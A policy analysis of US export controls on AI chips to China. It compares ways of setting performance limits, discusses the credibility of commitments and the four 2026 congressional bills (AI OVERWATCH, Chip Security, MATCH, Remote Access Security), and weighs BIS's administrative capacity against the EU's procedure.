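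A limit could instead follow the market automatically. Sandia National Laboratory suggested that the Secretary of Commerce determine every six months which American processors had entered mass production, and set the limit at a multiple of one processor's performance. Other experts proposed requiring licenses only for computers fast enough to rank among the world's 500 most powerful, using a list two universities maintained. A government official objected that Sandia's method would set the limit without regard to national security.

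This objection is stronger for AI chips. Suppose the limit is a third of the TPP of Nvidia's best chip. In January 2024 that was the H100, so the limit would have been about 5,300. In January 2026 it was the B300, with a TPP of about 54,000, so the limit would have been about 18,000, high enough for China to buy the H200. The limit would have more than tripled in two years because American chips improved, regardless of what Chinese companies could make themselves.

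BIS has adjusted its limits in a similar way without a formula. In January 2024, its limit of 4,800 was 30% of an H100's TPP. In January 2026, it set a limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review, which was 39% of a B300's TPP. The two limits have different legal effects, but this suggests that officials judge a chip partly by how far it is behind the best American one.

### A limit based on China's best chip

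John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, wants to base the export limit on the chips China can make itself. Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025) reports that he first proposed this in July 2025, after the government promised to license the H20. In a letter that the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) released in August, he called it a "rolling technical threshold". American companies could sell China chips no more than marginally better than the best one it makes in commercial quantities. BIS would update the limit based on a yearly intelligence assessment, using TPP, performance density, connection speed and memory bandwidth.

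Moolenaar did not define "marginally", so suppose it means 10%. Huawei's leading chip in January 2026 was probably still the Ascend 910C. Its published specifications imply a TPP of about 12,000, and its memory moves about 3,200 gigabytes a second. The 910C combines two processors like the one in the 910B, Huawei's main AI chip in January 2024, so the 910B has roughly half of each. The limits would have been:

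January 2024: TPP of 6,600 and memory bandwidth of 1,760 gigabytes a second

January 2026: TPP of 13,200 and memory bandwidth of 3,520 gigabytes a second

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | January 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 40-gigabyte version | 4,992 | 1,555 | Allowed | Allowed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Blocked by memory | Blocked by memory |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Blocked by both | Blocked by TPP |
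| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Not yet on sale | Blocked by both |

On these two measures, the proposal would have allowed the older A100, which BIS had restricted since 2022, and blocked the H20, which BIS allowed until April 2025. By 2026 Nvidia could have sold an H100 with a sixth of its computing power disabled, which would still have left it with more than five times the computing power of an H20. The limit on performance density would probably have required Nvidia to disable more, because Huawei needs more silicon than Nvidia does for the same computing power.

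Small choices change these results. If "marginally" meant a third instead of 10%, the H100 would pass in 2026. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* says the H20 outperformed anything mass-produced in China. That is true of its memory, but the 910C has five times the H20's computing power. Officials would also have to decide what counts as Chinese production, because Huawei relied on stockpiled Samsung memory and some processors from TSMC. If they counted only memory made in China, the limit could be much lower.

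The main objection is that the limit depends on intelligence about Chinese factories, and estimates of Huawei's output differ severalfold. The limit would also rise whenever Chinese chips improved. Moolenaar could reply that a ban on chips no better than Huawei's would do little except give Huawei more customers. He objects that American benchmarks would let Chinese AI advance much faster than China's own chips allow.

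### Limits on quantity and use

None of these limits on individual chips solves the clustering problem that GAO described in 2000. A buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though it pays for extra electricity and connections. Moolenaar therefore also proposed capping China's total computing power, including power from Chinese-made chips, at 10% of the American total.

The 10% cap could require BIS to refuse every sale. The Institute for Progress's forecast for 2026 implies the equivalent of about 3.6 million H100s inside China, which would exceed the cap if the United States had fewer than 36 million. To apply the cap, officials would need reliable totals for both countries, but they have no reliable count of smuggled chips.

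BIS already caps H200 sales to China at half of what American customers have bought. This cap is easier to calculate because it needs only sales figures, but CNAS (2026), a research institute in Washington, estimated that it could let China buy as many as 850,000 H200s. If the government approved every type of chip that the January 2026 rule newly allows, the total could reach the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s.

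A limit on use, such as a ban on nuclear weapons work, does not need updating when computers get faster. The government tried this from 1996 to 2000 by applying a stricter limit to military buyers in tier 3 than to civilian ones. The main objection is that officials cannot see what a computer is doing. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe how Russia reportedly evaded the rules to install 16 IBM computers at a nuclear weapons laboratory, and how a Sun Microsystems computer reached a Chinese military research institute. In January 2002 Commerce had a backlog of about 700 inspections. Officials told GAO that even remote monitoring could not show which application a computer was running.

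Even limits on use often contain a number. The 2026 rule on rented computing power, for example, has a fixed threshold of 12 million TPP. As chips improve, more small customers will exceed that threshold unless BIS raises it.

### Should the formula be public?

A chip takes years to design, so a company needs to know roughly what the limit will be when the chip goes on sale. A published formula helps if the company can predict its inputs. Nvidia knows its own future products, so it could forecast a limit based on the best American chip. A limit based on Chinese chips would be harder to forecast, because the company would have to guess both Huawei's progress and the government's assessment of it.

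A published formula also lets chip designers see exactly what to avoid. Nvidia took about a month to offer the A800, and BIS took a year to restrict it. The government can prevent such workarounds by keeping its criteria private or changing them by letter, but that can be expensive for companies, as the H20 letter was for Nvidia.

Designing a chip to fit a limit does harm only if the limit leaves out something important. If BIS is content to let China have any chip with a TPP below 2,400, the rule is working when a company designs one with a TPP of 2,368. The H20 became a problem because BIS later decided that memory mattered too. A formula that covers all four of Moolenaar's measures would leave fewer gaps, though designers might still find one, perhaps in how efficiently a chip uses power or how well it handles a new number format. BIS could keep the power to close such gaps and give companies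 a fixed period to sell chips they had already designed, with monthly limits so that buyers could not stockpile them.

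## Who should be able to change a control?

BIS can rewrite almost any chip control in a day, and the president can order it to. This lets the government respond quickly to smuggling, new chips and chances for a deal. It also means nobody can count on a restriction or permission lasting longer than the officials in charge want it to. In late 2026, leaders of both parties in Congress were trying to take back part of this power.

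### Why a promise may not be believed

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the underlying problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government may announce the policy that suits it best today and later find that it would do better to abandon it. People who foresee this will ignore the announcement. In one of their examples, a government says it will never build dams on a flood plain because it wants to keep people from building houses there. People build anyway because they expect that once the houses exist, the government will want to protect them and will build the dams.

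Those who want to keep China dependent on American chips have the same problem. Suppose that dependence is worth 4 to the United States while sales continue, and that cutting off dependent companies in a crisis would be worth 6. The promise to keep selling is then not worth keeping. Chinese companies can see this, so they avoid becoming dependent, and the United States gets nothing. They should believe the promise only if:

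value of keeping it + cost of breaking it > gain from breaking it

If a law lowered the payoff from breaking the promise by 3, the United States would keep selling and get its payoff of 4, so it would gain from having less freedom.

Such a commitment has a drawback when circumstances change. If the power to suspend the Affiliates Rule had belonged to Congress alone, the president could not have offered to suspend it in Busan in return for rare earths. But Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator who cannot concede something can be in a stronger position, because the other side may stop asking for it. Nobody knows whether China would have stopped asking for the suspension or kept its rare-earth controls.

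### The four bills

| Bill | What it would do | Effect on the executive's freedom |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban the best AI chips for China and some other countries, and give Congress notice of licenses for weaker ones | Less freedom to permit sales |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to check where exported AI chips are | A new duty, with a waiver |
| MATCH Act | Make officials seek allied controls on chipmaking tools, and apply American ones if the allies refuse | Less freedom to leave gaps alone |
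| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department license the remote use of controlled chips | More freedom to restrict |

The Remote Access Security Act would strengthen BIS's legal authority over rented computing, where its claim is weakest. Kasanmascheff notes in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the Commerce Department would first have to determine that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy.

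### What a 30-day review could block

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act after President Trump allowed H200 sales to China. The committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025) compares the bill's review procedure to the one Congress has used for arms sales since 1976.

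In June 2026, Mast offered a version for the annual defense bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). BIS would have to send two congressional committees each application and proposed license at least 30 days before approving it. BIS would also have to certify, with supporting analysis, that the chips would not help China's military, reduce the supply for American buyers or harm the American lead in installed computing power. Congress could stop the license by enacting a joint resolution within those 30 days.

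Like a bill, a joint resolution must pass both houses and get the president's signature, unless two thirds of each house vote to override a veto. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress must follow this full process to cancel executive decisions, so Congress cannot give itself the power to cancel them any other way.

BIS works for the president, so he would probably support any license it proposed and veto a resolution against that license. If every member votes, overriding the veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. To override a veto, they would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to join them.

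The 30-day deadline makes blocking a license even harder. The Constitution gives the president ten days, excluding Sundays, to act on a bill. If a resolution reached him after about the eighteenth day, he could hold it until the 30 days ran out, and BIS could issue the license. The June text doubles the notice period for licenses submitted between July 10 and September 7, when Congress is often away, but it does not extend the 30 days in which Congress must enact the resolution. The omission looks like a drafting mistake.

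The record on arms sales is discouraging for supporters of the bill. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Trump vetoed them, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

The review would therefore mostly give Congress information and time. In November 2026, Mast's committee published records of chip licenses that BIS had approved by May. Under his bill, the committee would have seen each license a month before approval and could have objected in public. That might deter a president from approving a sale that would embarrass him.

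Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced a stricter bill in August 2025. According to congress.wiki's summary, no advanced AI chip could go to China unless Congress passed a joint resolution allowing that particular shipment, with narrow exceptions. Inaction by Congress would therefore block a sale, whereas Mast's bill would let it go ahead. Because Congress rarely finds time to vote on single shipments, Krishnamoorthi's bill would be close to a permanent ban.

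### What the law would fix in place

The AI OVERWATCH Act's standing ban would limit the executive more than the review would. Under the June text, BIS would have to refuse every license for a data center chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more. For chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, the limit is much lower, generally a TPP of 4,800. BIS could still license the H200, which has a TPP of 15,832, because it is older, but would have to refuse a new chip with a third of its computing power. The lower limit would stop Nvidia from designing another advanced chip for China, but officials could find it hard to explain why the faster chip is allowed.

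BIS could not change these limits until 24 months after the Commerce Department sent Congress a national AI strategy, and a committee of several departments would have to approve any change by majority vote. The Senate bill contains the same wait. BIS would keep its general power to restrict more chips, so in practice the wait would only prevent it from relaxing the limits. Two years is long enough for such limits to go out of date, as the computer limits of the 1990s did.

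How long the ban would last is unclear. The June text has no end date. *Tech* (2026), posted by Senator Jim Banks's office, reports that the Senate shortened its version from two years to 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe a revised draft from November as permanent, but Eastland, writing for Bloomberg on December 4, put the ban's length at 18 months or more. The length greatly affects the executive's freedom, because if the ban ended after 18 months, a president could start offering Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in trade talks in mid-2028.

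The June text shows that a law can be as abrupt as an "is informed" letter. The text would cancel every existing license for these chips on the day it took effect, including approvals for hundreds of thousands of H200s. BIS would also have to refuse every new application within one business day, and keep doing so until 14 days after the Commerce Department's strategy reached Congress. The text sets no deadline for the strategy, so the length of the freeze would depend on how quickly the department wrote it.

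### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act responds to smuggling. Its House version (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*) would require the Commerce Department to propose rules within 270 days and finish them within a year. Exported AI chips would then need a mechanism that shows whether someone has illegally diverted them. On-site inspections could meet this requirement, as could statements from a trusted American company that it still controls its chips.

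Another permitted method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server in a known place. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, proposed it in 2024. No signal can travel faster than light, or about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 3,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of Singapore and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, since a busy network also causes delays. The method also requires each chip to hold a secret key that a smuggler cannot copy to another device.

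Huizenga's text does not require a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or any change to hardware. The Commerce Department could waive the bill's requirements with 30 days' notice to Congress if, among other conditions, the requirements placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. The bill keeps BIS's exemption from the general law on rulemaking, but it requires the department to publish a proposal and ask for comments before the rules bind anyone. BIS usually puts rules into effect first and asks for comments afterward. Stockpiling is a smaller worry here because the rules would not cut buyers off.

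### Pressure on allies

The MATCH Act deals with the delay between American and allied controls on chipmaking tools. US officials would first negotiate with allied governments. If an ally did not adopt matching controls, the United States would apply its own to that country's companies, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The threat might speed up the talks, but Congress would be writing the rules for a Dutch company's sales to China.

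The Dutch government objected to the bill on behalf of ASML, which expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Negotiators later softened the bill. Eastland reports that toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas an earlier version would have banned such servicing.

### The defense bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, and presidents find it hard to veto, so members try to attach bills that might not pass alone. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace, in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, that President Trump wants the military spending and would have to sign almost anything that came with it. Congress can rarely override a veto of a joint resolution to stop one license, but once a year it can set a general rule in a bill the president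 needs.

Senator Banks tried to change chip export rules by statute in 2025 with the GAIN AI Act. Under the text in the Congressional Record (2025), a company applying to send advanced chips to China or another country of concern would have had to certify that American buyers had a right of first refusal. The Senate passed a defense bill containing the measure 77 to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Nvidia lobbied against the measure with White House support, and negotiators left it out of the final bill that December.

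A month later, BIS included a similar condition on US supply in its H200 rule. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) describes this as adopting the "core principles" of GAIN AI. Banks got much of the bill's content but not the permanence of a statute, since BIS can remove the condition whenever it chooses.

In 2026 the three chip bills got further at the same stage. Eastland reports that on December 3 Senator Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts to the defense bill. The Remote Access Security Act is not one of the three, although the AI OVERWATCH Act now includes limits on remote access.

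By December 5 negotiators had not released the final text, and neither house had voted on it. In July the House had passed its own defense bill, which lacked comparable chip provisions, by 216 votes to 212, and a Senate vote to begin debating another defense bill had failed 50 to 46. Disputes unrelated to chips, such as one over military cooperation with Israel, could still delay the package. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that both bills expire if Congress does not finish by January 3, 2027, and that Democrats would then control the committees writing new ones. The chip measures would probably get another chance because they have support in both parties. The House committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 and a version of the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0.

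### Who wants Congress to decide?

Democrats mainly object to the president using controls in trade talks. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, said in September that Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". Senator Warren wants Congress to set the policy by law. Republican sponsors avoid criticizing the president and emphasize China's military. Banks presents his bill as writing Trump's policy into law. That is accurate for Blackwell chips, which Trump has repeatedly said China should not have.

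The administration has been less consistent. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act in January. In July the administration had still not taken a public position on the three bills. In September a White House spokesman called the administration's export controls the most rigorous in modern history.

Nvidia changed its position in late 2026. It had called the GAIN AI Act harmful, and Banks says the company spent $5 million lobbying against the bill. On November 30, Nvidia announced that specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its chip-tracking software. It also signaled that it might support limits on sales to American adversaries, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. At the Senate hearing on December 3, Jensen Huang said that American companies should get the best chips.

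The change may have more to do with circumstances than conviction. Huang's relationship with a suspected spy had made opposition risky, and Nvidia was already telling investors to expect no revenue from China. Offering its own tracking system could also help it avoid a stricter one. But Nvidia and others had argued against the Chip Security Act on the grounds that tracking might be technically impossible, and the announcement undermines that argument.

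Other technology companies still opposed the bills in September. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, told Congress that even the impression of government control over American chips would drive customers away. Beijing had already given them an example by questioning whether the H20 contained hidden features. Anthropic was an exception to the industry's lobbying.

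China's embassy in Washington said the bills would cause "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains, as Chow reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Beijing also has a practical reason to prefer BIS rules to laws. It got a BIS rule suspended in six weeks, but a president cannot promise what Congress will do.

### Can BIS do the work?

All of these designs depend on BIS, which has struggled with its existing duties. In August 2025 Reuters reported that turmoil and near paralysis at the agency had stalled thousands of license applications for destinations around the world. In October the National Foreign Trade Council told the president that the pending applications were worth billions of dollars.

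A backlog of license applications restricts exports without any official deciding to restrict them. It has no written terms, end date or stated purpose, and it affects allies as well as China. BIS's regulations set a 90-day limit for resolving an application or referring it to the president, with some pauses allowed, but an applicant who hears nothing by the deadline does not get a license automatically.

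The work each new application requires is probably a bigger difficulty than the number of applications. BIS handled about 38,000 applications in fiscal year 2023, in an average of 38 days. By its own estimates, the Affiliates Rule, the H200 policy, the rule on rented computing power and the end of open-ended permission for the factories in China would together add about 1,450 a year, or less than 4%. But each of these can require officials to trace owners, inspect data centers or negotiate conditions. The AI OVERWATCH Act would add four certifications and the supporting analysis to every chip license for China. If Congress provided no extra staff, the time needed to prepare these documents could block more sales than joint resolutions would.

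Agencies within the executive branch also disagree. By May 2026, BIS had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, and both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. BIS had also shared its proposed conditions for H200 sales with Nvidia. Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others for edits and passed on their views in a call with several agencies, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). It is unclear whether BIS accepted any changes. The Commerce Department said agencies routinely discuss conditions with applicants.

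The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule on rented computing power. The rule tightened policy quickly, but the officials who must interpret it and grant the licenses did not design it. A company trying to predict the next change has to watch several offices without knowing which will have the president's support.

### The European procedure

The European Union's executive, the European Commission, can amend the common list of dual-use goods, which are civilian goods with possible military uses. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within two months. Either can extend that period by another two months. Each can block a change on its own, Parliament with a majority of its members and the Council with a qualified majority of governments, and no president can veto the objection. European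 lawmakers could therefore block a change to the list much more easily than Congress could block a license under the AI OVERWATCH Act.

National authorities decide on individual sales, so the veto does not apply to them. The Commission also has less freedom than BIS to choose what to control, because its changes to the list must follow international commitments. Changing the common rules is slow, but a member country can act alone on grounds of public security, which can be faster. The Netherlands did this with chipmaking machines in 2023.

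The Commission adopted an update to the list on September 8, 2025, and it took effect on November 15. A two-month wait like this gives buyers time to stock up.

### Different rules for tightening and loosening

One reason to let the executive tighten a control at once is that buyers would stockpile if they had notice. This doesn't apply to loosening a control, because buyers have no reason to rush before a sale becomes legal. A law could therefore let BIS tighten controls overnight but require it to wait 30 days before relaxing one. The wait would hinder negotiations little. In 2025, for example, it would have delayed the suspension of the Affiliates Rule by less than three weeks.

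The objection is that controls would then accumulate, because officials could add one in a day but would need a month, and perhaps a political fight, to remove it. An expiry date, such as the Senate's 18 months, would counter this by forcing Congress to decide again.

Such a law also would not make American promises to buyers more believable. To do that, Congress would have to limit how fast BIS can tighten controls, and none of the four bills does so. Congress set a similar limit in 1985, when it amended the earlier export law to generally stop presidents from using foreign policy controls to block deliveries under contracts already signed. The amendment did not apply to national security controls, and Congress would probably want the same exception today, which would leave most chip sales unprotected. Giving licensed customers a fixed wind-down period would protect them better and still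 let BIS end the sales.
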